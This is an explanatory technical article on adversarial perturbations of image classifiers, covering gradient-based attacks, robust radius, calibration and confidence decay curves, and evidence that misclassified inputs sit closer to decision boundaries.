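# Why misclassified inputs are less robust to adversarial perturbation, and what confidence decay curves show

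## Classifiers, confidence and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to assign it one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and most of them are sensitive to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that someone has chosen, with knowledge of the model, to move its output in a given direction. Researchers mostly start with pictures that the classifier gets right and look for ways to make it fail. The same procedure works just as well on pictures that the classifier already gets wrong, and researchers have noticed that changing a wrong label usually takes a smaller perturbation than changing a right one.

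Two pictures from *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) illustrate this. The researchers trained a network to tell cats from dogs after removing all the black cats from its training pictures, so that light colouring became a cue for "cat". One test picture showed a dog, with a pale hand in the frame. The network labelled it a cat with high confidence, but a very slight change to the pixels turned the label into "dog". The other picture showed a cat and, relative to what its confidence would predict, needed more change than any other picture labelled "cat". A tiny perturbation of the same size, applied to each picture in the direction that works best against its label, will typically change the false "cat" label but not the true one. Bennette and colleagues picked these two pictures from the ends of a ranking, so they are no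 evidence of how common the pattern is.

### Logits, softmax and the decision boundary

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the values are all positive and add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

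Here is a made-up case with three classes. The last two columns give the same picture after a small perturbation.

| Class | Logit | e to the logit | Probability | Logit, perturbed | Probability, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.844 | 1.9 | 0.422 |
| dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 2.1 | 0.515 |
| rabbit | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.0 | 0.063 |

The classifier predicts "cat" for the original picture with confidence 0.844. Confidence here always means the softmax probability of the predicted class on the unperturbed input, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability. The logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus the next highest logit, in this case 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0.

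Margin and confidence are closely related, but with more than two classes, confidence can change while the margin stays the same. If the rabbit logit were 1.0 instead of 0.0, the margin would still be 2.0, but the confidence would drop to 0.79, because softmax gives every class some probability, whereas the margin depends only on the top two classes.

In the perturbed picture, the logit for "dog" is now higher than the logit for "cat", so at some point during the perturbation the two were equal and the margin was zero. The pictures at which the top two logits tie make up the decision boundary, which divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one or more for each label. In a purely linear classifier, the boundaries are flat and each region is a polyhedron (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015, *DeepFool*), but in a deep network the boundaries curve. The margin is a difference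 between scores, so a margin of 2.0 does not by itself determine how much the pixels have to change before the label does.

The perturbation also cut the probability of "cat" from 0.844 to 0.422. A confidence decay curve shows how this probability falls as the size of the perturbation increases.

### The size of a perturbation

The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm, which reduces the list of pixel changes to a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the common choices. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many other values change.

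A perturbation size, written ε, means little unless the norm is stated. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel). If these run from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file is 1/255, or about 0.004. Shifting every number by one step gives a perturbation with an L-infinity size of 0.004 and an L2 size of about 0.22. Shifting a single number by 0.22 gives the same L2 size but an L-infinity size 55 times larger. Carlini and Wagner add that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

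### Two ways to build a perturbation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to show how tiny changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose the difference between the cat logit and the dog logit is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, with weights that average 0.1 in absolute value. An attacker can change every value by 1/255, or about 0.004, raising it where the weight is negative and lowering it where the weight is positive. This lowers the difference by 3,072 × 0.1 / 255, or about 1.2, so doubling the change is more than enough to erase a margin of 2.0. Random noise of the same size as the original change would typically shift the difference by only about 0.02, because its effects mostly cancel out, while the attacker's changes all lower the difference.

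In a real network the weights are not there to read off, but the gradient does the same job. The attacker picks a label and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label (0.17 for "cat" in the original picture above, 0.86 in the perturbed one). The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per pixel value, showing how the loss would respond if that value rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction:

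x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

where x is the picture and y the chosen label. Moving every value by the full amount makes sense under the L-infinity norm, since only the largest change counts and the rest are free. For a linear two-class model this single step is the most damaging perturbation of its size. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient itself changes as the picture moves.

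Projected gradient descent deals with that by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack. If a step takes the picture outside the allowed limit, the attack projects it back inside before the next step. Under the L-infinity norm, this means clipping each pixel value to a fixed range around its original value. With a limit of 8/255, a pixel value that began at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale has to stay between 92 and 108, however many steps the attack takes. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step case of this attack.

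The repeated version is a search, so it can miss the best perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is encouraging for anyone who uses the method to measure robustness, but it doesn't prove that no better perturbation exists.

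When the prediction is wrong, it matters which label is used as y in the formula. Attacks normally use the true label, since their purpose is to cause errors. But if the picture shows a dog and the classifier outputs "cat", raising the loss for "dog" makes "dog" even less likely and may well reinforce the mistake. To test how robust the wrong prediction is, the attack has to raise the loss for "cat" instead. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) does this by using the predicted label in the loss in place of the true one. This method treats right and wrong predictions identically and can be used on pictures whose true labels are unknown.

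### Robust radius

The robust radius of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. In symbols, with ŷ(x) for the predicted class and δ for the perturbation:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x)

The robust radius of a picture is the distance, in the chosen norm, from the picture to the edge of the region where the classifier assigns the same label. This definition doesn't depend on the true label, so misclassified pictures have a robust radius too. If the classifier labels a dog "cat", the radius is the distance to the nearest change of label, whether the new label is "rabbit" or, correctly, "dog".

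Some researchers have defined robustness differently. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, stress that their measure is independent of the true labels, and note that an earlier one by Szegedy and colleagues used the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. That perturbation is zero for an image that is already misclassified. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, the easiest attack needs a change of 0 in 20% of cases. Under such a definition, wrong predictions would automatically be less robust, so comparing them with correct ones would be uninformative.

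Finding the exact radius is hard. A successful attack of size ε proves that the radius is at most ε, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the radius is larger, because a better attack might have succeeded. A lower bound requires a verifier, a program that proves that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, used a verifier in a binary search to find the radius to within 0.001. Each query took 11 seconds on average for a network of only 100 neurons. A faster verifier took under a second but sometimes failed to prove that a label was stable when it was, so the radii it gave were underestimates. Most measurements on large networks rely on attacks, so any error in them overestimates the radius.

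### Correct, confident and stable

A prediction can be confident, correct or robust to perturbation, and each of these properties can occur without the other two. It is easy to mistake confidence for correctness, or robustness for either.

A prediction can be correct without being confident or robust. Fawzi and colleagues describe a toy task in which every picture contains one line, vertical or horizontal, and the vertical pictures are also very slightly brighter than the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that adds up the pixel values sorts every picture correctly. With 25 pixels and a brightness shift of 0.01 up or down, its score is 0.05 away from the boundary. Treated as a logit margin between two classes, that gives a confidence of 0.51. Changing each pixel by 0.01 is enough to move any of the pictures to the boundary.

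For confidence alone, the dog with the pale hand will do: high probability, wrong label, and a slight change ends it.

Stability is easiest to achieve on its own, without confidence or accuracy. Fawzi and colleagues mention a classifier that gives the same output for every input. If its logits for cat, dog and rabbit are always 0.2, 0 and 0, no perturbation can change its label, but its confidence is only 0.38 and it misclassifies every dog and rabbit. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports less extreme cases, in which models make many "stable but wrong" predictions under mild changes such as blur and small rotations rather than attacks. The paper uses accuracy to mean agreement with the true label, and consistency to mean only the model's agreement with itself.

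Confidence can change while correctness and robustness stay the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) recommends a correction called temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant. Dividing the logits 3.0, 1.0 and 0.0 by two lowers the confidence in "cat" from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the logits stays the same for this picture and for every perturbed version of it, so neither the prediction's correctness nor its robust radius changes.

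### Detecting errors, and calibration

In practice, the true label of a new picture is unknown, so misclassification detection ranks a model's predictions by a score that can be computed without it. The aim is for wrong predictions to rank lowest, so that a user can set a threshold and distrust or check the predictions below it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the model's confidence, as the baseline for other methods to beat. The robust radius is another candidate.

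Hendrycks and Gimpel compare scores using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of correct predictions that pass the threshold against the share of wrong ones that pass, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

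A model might make five predictions, three correct with confidences 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong with confidences 0.70 and 0.40. The correct prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The exception is 0.60 against 0.70. Only the order matters, so halving all five scores would leave the AUROC unchanged. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the measure is less suitable when one group is far larger than the other, as when a model is right 98% of the time, so they also report a second measure based on precision.

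Calibration concerns the values that the AUROC ignores. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, in the example that Guo and colleagues give, 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error measures the shortfall. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

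ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

with nₘ predictions in bin m and n in all. Try it on the same five predictions with two bins, split at 0.5. The lower bin holds only the wrong prediction at 0.40, a gap of 0.40. The upper bin holds the other four, with an average confidence of 0.7625 and three correct, a gap of 0.0125. Weighted by one fifth and four fifths, the error comes to 0.09. Use five equal bins instead and it jumps to 0.27, on identical data. Five predictions are far too few for this measure, of course (Guo and colleagues used 15 bins on test sets that mostly ran to thousands of items), but the dependence on bins never quite goes away.

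A well-calibrated model can still be bad at detecting its own mistakes. For example, a model that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence scores are useless for picking out mistakes. Calibration also differs in kind from robustness. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe robustness as a distance among inputs and calibration as a comparison among outputs.

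## What a confidence decay curve measures

To draw a confidence decay curve, one notes the class that a model predicts on the original input, keeps following that class, and plots its probability as larger and larger perturbations push against it. In symbols, with ŷ for the class predicted on the original input x:

p(ε) = probability of ŷ at x + δ(ε), where ‖δ(ε)‖ ≤ ε

The attack chooses the perturbation δ(ε) to make this probability as small as it can. The curve starts at the model's confidence in ŷ at ε = 0 and keeps tracking the probability of ŷ even after the predicted label changes. The definition doesn't use the true label, so both correct and wrong predictions have curves.

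An ideal curve would use the perturbation that lowers confidence most within each limit. It could never rise, because every perturbation allowed under a smaller limit is also allowed under a larger one. Real attacks can miss the worst perturbation, so measured curves lie on or above the ideal one.

The robust radius can be hard to read off the curve. With two classes, the label changes when the probability reaches 0.5, but with K classes it can change anywhere between 1/K and 0.5. In the previous section's cat picture, the label had already changed to "dog" when the probability of "cat" was 0.422. Recording the label or the logit margin next to the probability is therefore useful when there are many classes.

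### A fixed direction or a fresh attack at each size

The curve that takes the least computation needs only one gradient. The experimenter computes the fast gradient sign direction at the original image, then moves along it step by step. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a handwritten 4, plotting the logits of all ten digits against the perturbation size ε. The logits were piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

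The direction that does most damage at the start may not stay the best one, however. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pushed each picture towards the class that the network considered least likely, once with a single step and once with many small steps. This is how often the network's top label was still right:

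| Largest change to a pixel value (out of 255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

With one step, accuracy stops falling at 27% and then gradually rises, but with many steps it falls almost to zero. The accuracy in the first row therefore levels off because the one-step attack is limited, not because the network is robust. A probability curve drawn along one fixed direction can level off for the same reason, though the figures here are accuracies. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the fast gradient sign method left some labels unchanged even at very large ε.

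The alternative is to run a new attack, such as projected gradient descent, at every size. Ten sizes with 20 steps each take 200 gradients per picture instead of one. The perturbations at neighbouring sizes may also point in different directions, so the curve no longer describes a single path away from the picture. Each search can miss the lowest possible probability by a different amount, so the measured probability may be higher at 4/255 than at 3/255. Keeping the lowest probability found so far fixes this, because the perturbation that achieved it also fits within the larger limit.

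### The label under attack

Attacking the true label of a misclassified picture can reinforce the mistake, which would make the decay curve rise instead of fall.

Suppose the picture with logits 3.0, 1.0 and 0.0 for cat, dog and rabbit really shows a dog. The gradient of the loss for a label y with respect to a class's logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is y. If an entry is positive, the attack tries to raise that logit.

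| Class | Probability | Gradient when attacking "cat" (predicted) | Gradient when attacking "dog" (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.844 | −0.156 | +0.844 |
| dog | 0.114 | +0.114 | −0.886 |
| rabbit | 0.042 | +0.042 | +0.042 |

How far each logit moves depends on the pixels, but an attack on "dog" pushes the "cat" logit up much harder than the "rabbit" logit, because "cat" is already more likely. If the logits ended up at 3.5, −0.5 and 0.0, the probability of the wrong answer, "cat", would rise from 0.844 to 0.954.

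With only two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so lowering the probability of the true class necessarily raises that of the wrong one. An experimenter who attacked the true label on every input would get falling curves for correct predictions and rising curves for wrong ones, and might conclude that misclassified inputs are more robust. The definition above avoids this problem because the attack is always on the predicted label.

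This problem doesn't arise in most attack research because, as Kurakin and colleagues remark, researchers are typically interested only in pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack. Kurakin and colleagues still recommend building perturbations from the predicted label instead of the true one, to avoid an effect they call label leaking. Networks that they had trained on one-step attacks scored better on attacked pictures than on clean ones, because a perturbation built from the true label contains information about that label, and the networks had learned to use it. The effect disappeared when they stopped using the true label to build the perturbations.

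*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three common definitions of "adversarial example". In the first, the model gives the perturbed input a different label than it gave the original. In the second, the perturbed input's label differs from the original input's true class, and in the third, it differs from the perturbed input's own true class. Decay curves fit the first definition. Under the second, a misclassified input already counts as an adversarial example before it is perturbed.

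An attack can also aim for a particular new label. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) searches for small perturbations that make a model classify misclassified inputs correctly, and calls the perturbed inputs hypocritical examples. With two classes, this is the same as attacking the predicted label. With more classes, the smallest perturbation that reaches the true label may be larger than the robust radius, because another wrong label may be closer. Finding that perturbation also requires knowing the true label, so this method can't flag errors on new inputs.

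The target can change the whole shape of a curve, as Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) showed in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*. They attacked 1,000 pictures of house numbers and plotted how much information, in bits, the predicted labels gave about the true ones. One of their networks was 90% accurate on clean pictures, and its predictions gave about 2.5 bits. When the attack turned every 0 into a 1, every 1 into a 2 and so on, accuracy fell to zero, but the information first fell and then climbed to its maximum, because anyone who knew the rule could recover the true digit from the wrong label. When the attack aimed at each wrong digit in turn, the information vanished and then recovered to only about 0.2 bits. Both targeted attacks needed stronger perturbations than an untargeted attack to do the same damage. Galloway and colleagues measured information across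 a group of pictures, not the probability of a class, but a confidence decay curve drawn with targeted attacks would also depend on the targets.

### Following the original class

Plotting the model's highest probability at each perturbation size, whichever class holds it, can hide a change of label. With two classes, that curve falls to 0.5 where the label changes, then rises as the new class becomes more probable. A prediction that starts at 0.95 can therefore end at 0.95 with the opposite label. Kalita and Singh point out that their own measure of confidence change has this weakness because it compares highest probabilities. A prediction can switch class and still score a change of almost zero. One of the alternatives they test follows the probability of the original class.

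The rebound also appears in average confidence. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) plots this average against the size of a fast gradient sign attack and finds a small rebound near ε = 0.14. The paper attributes it to most samples shifting from losing probability on the correct class to gaining it on a wrong one.

After a strong attack, the highest probability can even be greater for attacked pictures than for clean ones. Kalita and Singh ran projected gradient descent on 14 networks and used the highest probability to tell clean pictures from attacked ones, expecting clean pictures to score higher. The AUROC was 0.37 at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. The second value means that the attacked picture scored higher in almost 98% of pairs of clean and attacked pictures, because the attack had given a wrong class a very high probability.

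A confidence decay curve tracks a model's confidence in its original answer, not its confidence in a new one. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports on both for decision-making models given inputs with planted misleading evidence, using only tasks that each model had got right beforehand. For two of the models, Jev 1.13 and Luna Decisions, the probability of the right action fell in 97.36% of tasks. But Jev 1.13 chose a wrong action with a confidence of at least 0.8 in 42.64% of tasks, compared with 7.56% for Luna Decisions. These results don't form a decay curve because planted evidence has no perturbation size.

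### Two classes and a steadily falling margin

The two-class case shows what sets the speed of decay. If the predicted class has logit a and the other has logit b, softmax gives the predicted class a probability of eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Dividing the top and bottom by eᵃ leaves only the margin m = a − b:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Now suppose that the attack lowers the margin at a constant rate. With m₀ for the margin at the start and g for the local steepness, which is the margin lost per unit of perturbation:

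m(ε) = m₀ − gε

The label changes when the margin reaches zero, at ε = m₀/g. The slope of the probability curve follows from the chain rule:

dp/dε = −g · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. A very confident prediction whose margin shrinks steadily therefore loses probability slowly at first and fastest when the label changes, which makes the curve S-shaped.

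A linear classifier behaves exactly like this. Under the L-infinity norm, g is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as the logistic regression example in Goodfellow and colleagues shows. The classifier in the previous section had 3,072 weights averaging 0.1 in absolute value, so g is about 307 and a margin of 2.0 falls to zero at ε = 2.0/307, or about 0.0065.

In a deep network, the steepness g changes as the picture moves, so m₀/g is only a first estimate of the radius. DeepFool, an algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, makes this estimate, moves the picture by that amount, measures the margin and steepness again, and repeats until the label changes.

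With more than two classes, each competing class has its own margin and steepness. The first to overtake the predicted class is the one with the smallest ratio of margin to steepness, which may not be the runner-up. Suppose the model predicts "cat", while "dog" trails by 2.0 and gains 1 per unit of perturbation, and "rabbit" trails by 3.0 and gains 2 per unit. "Rabbit" overtakes "cat" after 1.5 units, whereas "dog" would need 2.0.

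### A lower start or a steeper fall

Two pairs of made-up predictions, each under one unit of perturbation, show why a fast fall in probability is ambiguous. The first pair differs only in starting margin, and the second only in steepness.

| Starting margin | Steepness g | Probability before | Probability after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
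| 3 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.222 |

In the first pair, the less confident prediction loses about twenty times as much probability, though both margins shrink at the same rate. Its curve is the other curve shifted by four units, so the prediction that started with a margin of 5 also loses 0.231 between ε = 4 and ε = 5. In the second pair, the predictions have the same confidence before the attack, and the extra loss is entirely due to greater steepness.

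The predictions in the second and fourth rows lose almost the same amount of probability for different reasons. On its own, a loss of 0.22 could mean either that a prediction started near the boundary or that it was unusually sensitive. Wrong predictions usually start with lower confidence, so they would tend to lose probability faster even if perturbations moved every margin equally.

Dividing each curve by its starting value, so that all curves begin at 1, doesn't remove the influence of that value. The prediction with a margin of 5 then loses 1.1% of its starting probability and the one with a margin of 1 loses 32%, so the gap grows from twentyfold to nearly twenty-eightfold. Relative curves are still useful for measuring how long a prediction keeps, say, half of its original probability.

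The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and with two classes they equal the margin. When confidence is plotted as log-odds, each prediction in the table becomes a straight line that starts at m₀ and falls by g per unit. The first two lines are parallel, while the last two start at the same point and fall at different rates. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) uses log-odds between pairs of classes in a similar way, to measure how an input responds to added noise.

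With more than two classes, the log-odds of the predicted class are slightly lower than its logit margin. In the cat picture, the margin is 2.0 but the log-odds are 1.69, because "rabbit" also has some of the probability.

Steepness also depends on the scale of the logits. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves both the margin m₀ and the steepness g. For a prediction with a margin of 5 and a steepness of 1, this increases the confidence lost in the first unit of perturbation from 0.011 to 0.043, but the label still changes at ε = 5. A difference in g between two networks can therefore reflect a difference in calibration, whereas the ratio m₀/g does not depend on the logit scale.

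Another way to separate the effect of the starting point from that of steepness is to compare correct and wrong predictions that began with the same confidence. If the wrong ones still fall faster, steepness is the likely reason. The starting confidences have to match closely. In a bin that runs from 0.9 to 1.0, for example, the correct predictions might start at 0.99 and the wrong ones at 0.92, all with a steepness of 1. One unit of perturbation then lowers confidence by 0.017 for the correct predictions and by 0.111 for the wrong ones, over six times as much, entirely because their starting confidences differ. With many classes it is safer to match on the margin as well, because predictions with equal confidence can have different margins.

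### Averages over a group

Researchers usually compare average curves for correct and wrong predictions. They have to fix these groups before the attack, because sorting the predictions again afterwards can make confidence appear to rise when it fell. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of correct predictions with margins of 5 and 1, all with a steepness of 1. Their average confidence is 0.862. An attack of size 2 reduces the margins to 3 and −1, which lowers the probability of the original class for every prediction. With the original groups, the average of these probabilities drops to 0.611. If the experimenter sorts again after the attack, only the predictions with a margin of 3 still count as correct, so the average confidence of correct predictions appears to rise from 0.862 to 0.953.

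Many published confidence figures mix the two stages. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) compares a network's confidence on clean pictures it classifies correctly with its confidence on the errors an attack then causes. For a network with ordinary training, the averages are 100.00% and 97.89%. The second figure is confidence in a different class, so the two-point difference does not measure decay. The attack reduced accuracy to zero, and if the wrong classes hold about 98% of the probability, the original classes can hold only about 2%, which means confidence in them decayed almost completely.

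A network in the same comparison that had trained on attacked pictures averaged 56.58% confidence on clean correct predictions and 75.00% on errors under attack. Its accuracy was 83.11% before the attack and 40.35% after it. About 28% of its wrong predictions after the attack were already wrong before it, so the attack did not cause all of them. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) likewise compares clean correct predictions with errors caused by attacks. That comparison tests whether confidence reveals a successful attack, not how quickly a model's ordinary mistakes change under perturbation.

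Accuracy figures can't show how confidence changes under attack. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives clean and robust accuracy for all 6,466 distinct network designs in NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection of small image classifiers. But accuracy under attack counts only how many labels are still right. A correct prediction whose probability fell from 0.99 to 0.51 counts the same as one whose probability didn't change, and a prediction that was wrong before the attack isn't counted.

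Even when the groups are fixed in advance, an average can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a model makes 100 correct predictions, each with a margin of 5, and 100 wrong predictions, 90 with a margin of 1 and 10 with a margin of 8. The steepness is 1 throughout, and the attack has size 3.

| Group | Average probability before | Average probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 correct, margin 5 | 0.993 | 0.881 |
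| 100 wrong, all together | 0.758 | 0.207 |
| 90 of the wrong ones, margin 1 | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| 10 of the wrong ones, margin 8 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

On average, the probability of the wrong predictions falls sharply, while that of the correct ones stays high. But ten of the errors have barely changed and now have higher probabilities than any correct prediction. A rule that trusts predictions whose probability stays above 0.8 would reject 90 errors but accept the ten with the highest confidence. Plotting the individual curves, or at least the upper tenth of each group, would show these ten errors.

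Averaging confidence also distorts the apparent steepness. Every prediction in the wrong group has a steepness of exactly 1, but the log-odds of the group's average confidence fall from 1.14 before the attack to −1.35 after it, which is only 0.83 per unit. Averaging the log-odds of the individual predictions instead gives the correct steepness.

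## Measurements of robustness on correct and wrong predictions

Few researchers have plotted confidence decay curves separately for correct and wrong predictions. Most of the evidence that wrong predictions are less robust comes from two simpler measurements, the robust radius and the share of random changes that alter the label. Both record whether the label changes but don't track how the probability changes before that.

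### Radii from a verifier

Liu and colleagues used a verifier called ERAN in their binary search for the radius. The search starts with the range 0 to 0.256 (in the L-infinity norm) and tests the midpoint, 0.128. If ERAN proves the label stable at that radius, the search moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. After eight or nine halvings, the range is about 0.001 wide, and they record its lower end as the radius.

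ERAN has an exact mode and an approximate one. The approximate mode passes the whole set of permitted images through the network at once, using a simple geometric shape that is certain to contain every possible output. If the whole shape falls on one side of the decision boundary, the label is stable. But the shape is usually bigger than the true set of outputs, so it can cross the boundary even when no permitted image's output does. ERAN then returns "unknown", which the search treats as a failure, so the approximate radius is never larger than the exact one. The exact mode resolves these cases with mixed integer programming, which is much slower because its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Each exact query took 11 seconds, and finding one exact radius took about a minute and a half.

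The first network that Liu and colleagues tested had three hidden layers of 30 neurons each and was 95.82% accurate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took the first 100 test images that it classified correctly and the first 100 that it misclassified, and measured each image's robustness radius both exactly and approximately. The correct predictions had much larger radii by both measures. Excluding images whose approximate radius was zero, the approximate radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones.

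The averages in their paper use approximate radii for only the first ten images in each group. For this network they are 0.0227 for correct predictions and 0.0056 for wrong ones, a fourfold gap. Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement on 33 more networks of different sizes and designs, and correct predictions had the larger average every time. On MNIST the ratio ranged from a little under two to about four. With so few images per group, no single ratio is strong evidence. The agreement across networks is more convincing, but it is weaker evidence than 34 independent tests would be, because networks trained on the same digits probably misclassify many of the same ones.

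The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network with 73.66% accuracy had average radii of 0.0017 for correct predictions and 0.0009 for wrong ones. Two variants of the network averaged 0.0025 against 0.0014, and 0.0008 against 0.0005. If Liu and colleagues kept the search tolerance of 0.001 that they give for the first network, the tolerance was as large as some of the radii being measured. They attribute the weaker CIFAR-10 results to the network's low accuracy, and note that verifiers could not yet handle the kinds of layer that more accurate networks use.

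They also tried rejecting every prediction whose approximate radius fell below a threshold. For this test they used a different MNIST network, a convolutional one with 98.62% accuracy, and again used the first 100 images in each group.

| Threshold | Correct predictions rejected | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0% | 14% |
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% |
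| 0.016 | 24% | 100% |

A random draw of 100 images per group gave similar results, with the 0.010 threshold rejecting 4% of the correct predictions and 80% of the wrong ones. The second sample of wrong predictions is hardly independent of the first, because the network made only about 138 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images, so any two sets of 100 errors must share at least 62.

Percentages within each group also don't show how rare the errors are. The 0.010 threshold would reject roughly 104 of the 138 errors in the whole test set, but it would also reject about 296 (3%) of the 9,862 correct predictions, so nearly three out of four rejected predictions would be correct.

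### Radii from attacks

Verifiers don't work on most networks used in practice, so Yan and Weng estimated radii with attacks instead. They tested two convolutional networks (a WideResNet and a DenseNet) on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence, on ImageNet. In all three, wrong predictions generally had smaller radii than correct ones.

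Their first estimator, RR-BS, searches only along the direction that the fast gradient sign method gives for the predicted label. It starts with a very small step and doubles it until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval between the last two steps, as in the search with the verifier. For example, if the label changes at a step of 0.0008 but not at 0.0004, the estimator next tries 0.0006. Each image takes one gradient and 25 evaluations of the network. The method assumes that the label changes only once along this direction. If the label changes and then changes back, the doubling can skip the nearest change, and the search can settle on a farther one.

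The second estimator, RR-Fast, replaces the search with a linear extrapolation. It takes one step of 0.01 in the same direction, measures how far each logit moves, and assumes the logits will keep moving at that rate. The cat picture from the earlier sections has logits of 3.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.0 for "rabbit". Suppose the step changes these to 2.6, 1.3 and 0.2. The lead over "dog" has shrunk from 2.0 to 1.3, or 70 per unit of perturbation, so "dog" should catch up at 2.0/70, or about 0.029. The lead over "rabbit" has shrunk from 3.0 to 2.4, or 60 per unit, so "rabbit" should catch up at 0.05. The estimated radius is the smaller of the two, 0.029. The estimator ignores any class that is falling further behind.

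RR-Fast needs only one gradient and two evaluations. On the same hardware it processed 825 images a second, compared with 60 for RR-BS and 6 for DeepFool, the repeated linear method described earlier.

For a ResNet18, another convolutional network, with standard training, Yan and Weng report median radii of 8.91 × 10⁻⁴ for correct predictions and 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ for wrong ones. The ratio is 5.3, but both radii are extremely small. The smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file is about 39 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times the larger median, so for at least half of the correct predictions, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is too small to store in the image's original format. The difference between the two groups here is a property of how the network responds to real-valued inputs, and is not visible in the pictures.

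*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion et al., 2020) measured the same gap earlier, with different attacks and norms. It ran DeepFool on random samples of 1,000 images under both the L2 and the L-infinity norm. The plots cover MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Misclassified images were significantly closer to the decision boundary on average than correctly classified ones, and their distances varied less. The same was true for networks trained on attacked images.

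When DeepFool failed to find a perturbation, Mickisch and colleagues added random noise to the image and tried again until the attack succeeded. Dropping the failures would have removed the most robust images from the averages, and probably more correct predictions than wrong ones.

### Flip rates under random changes

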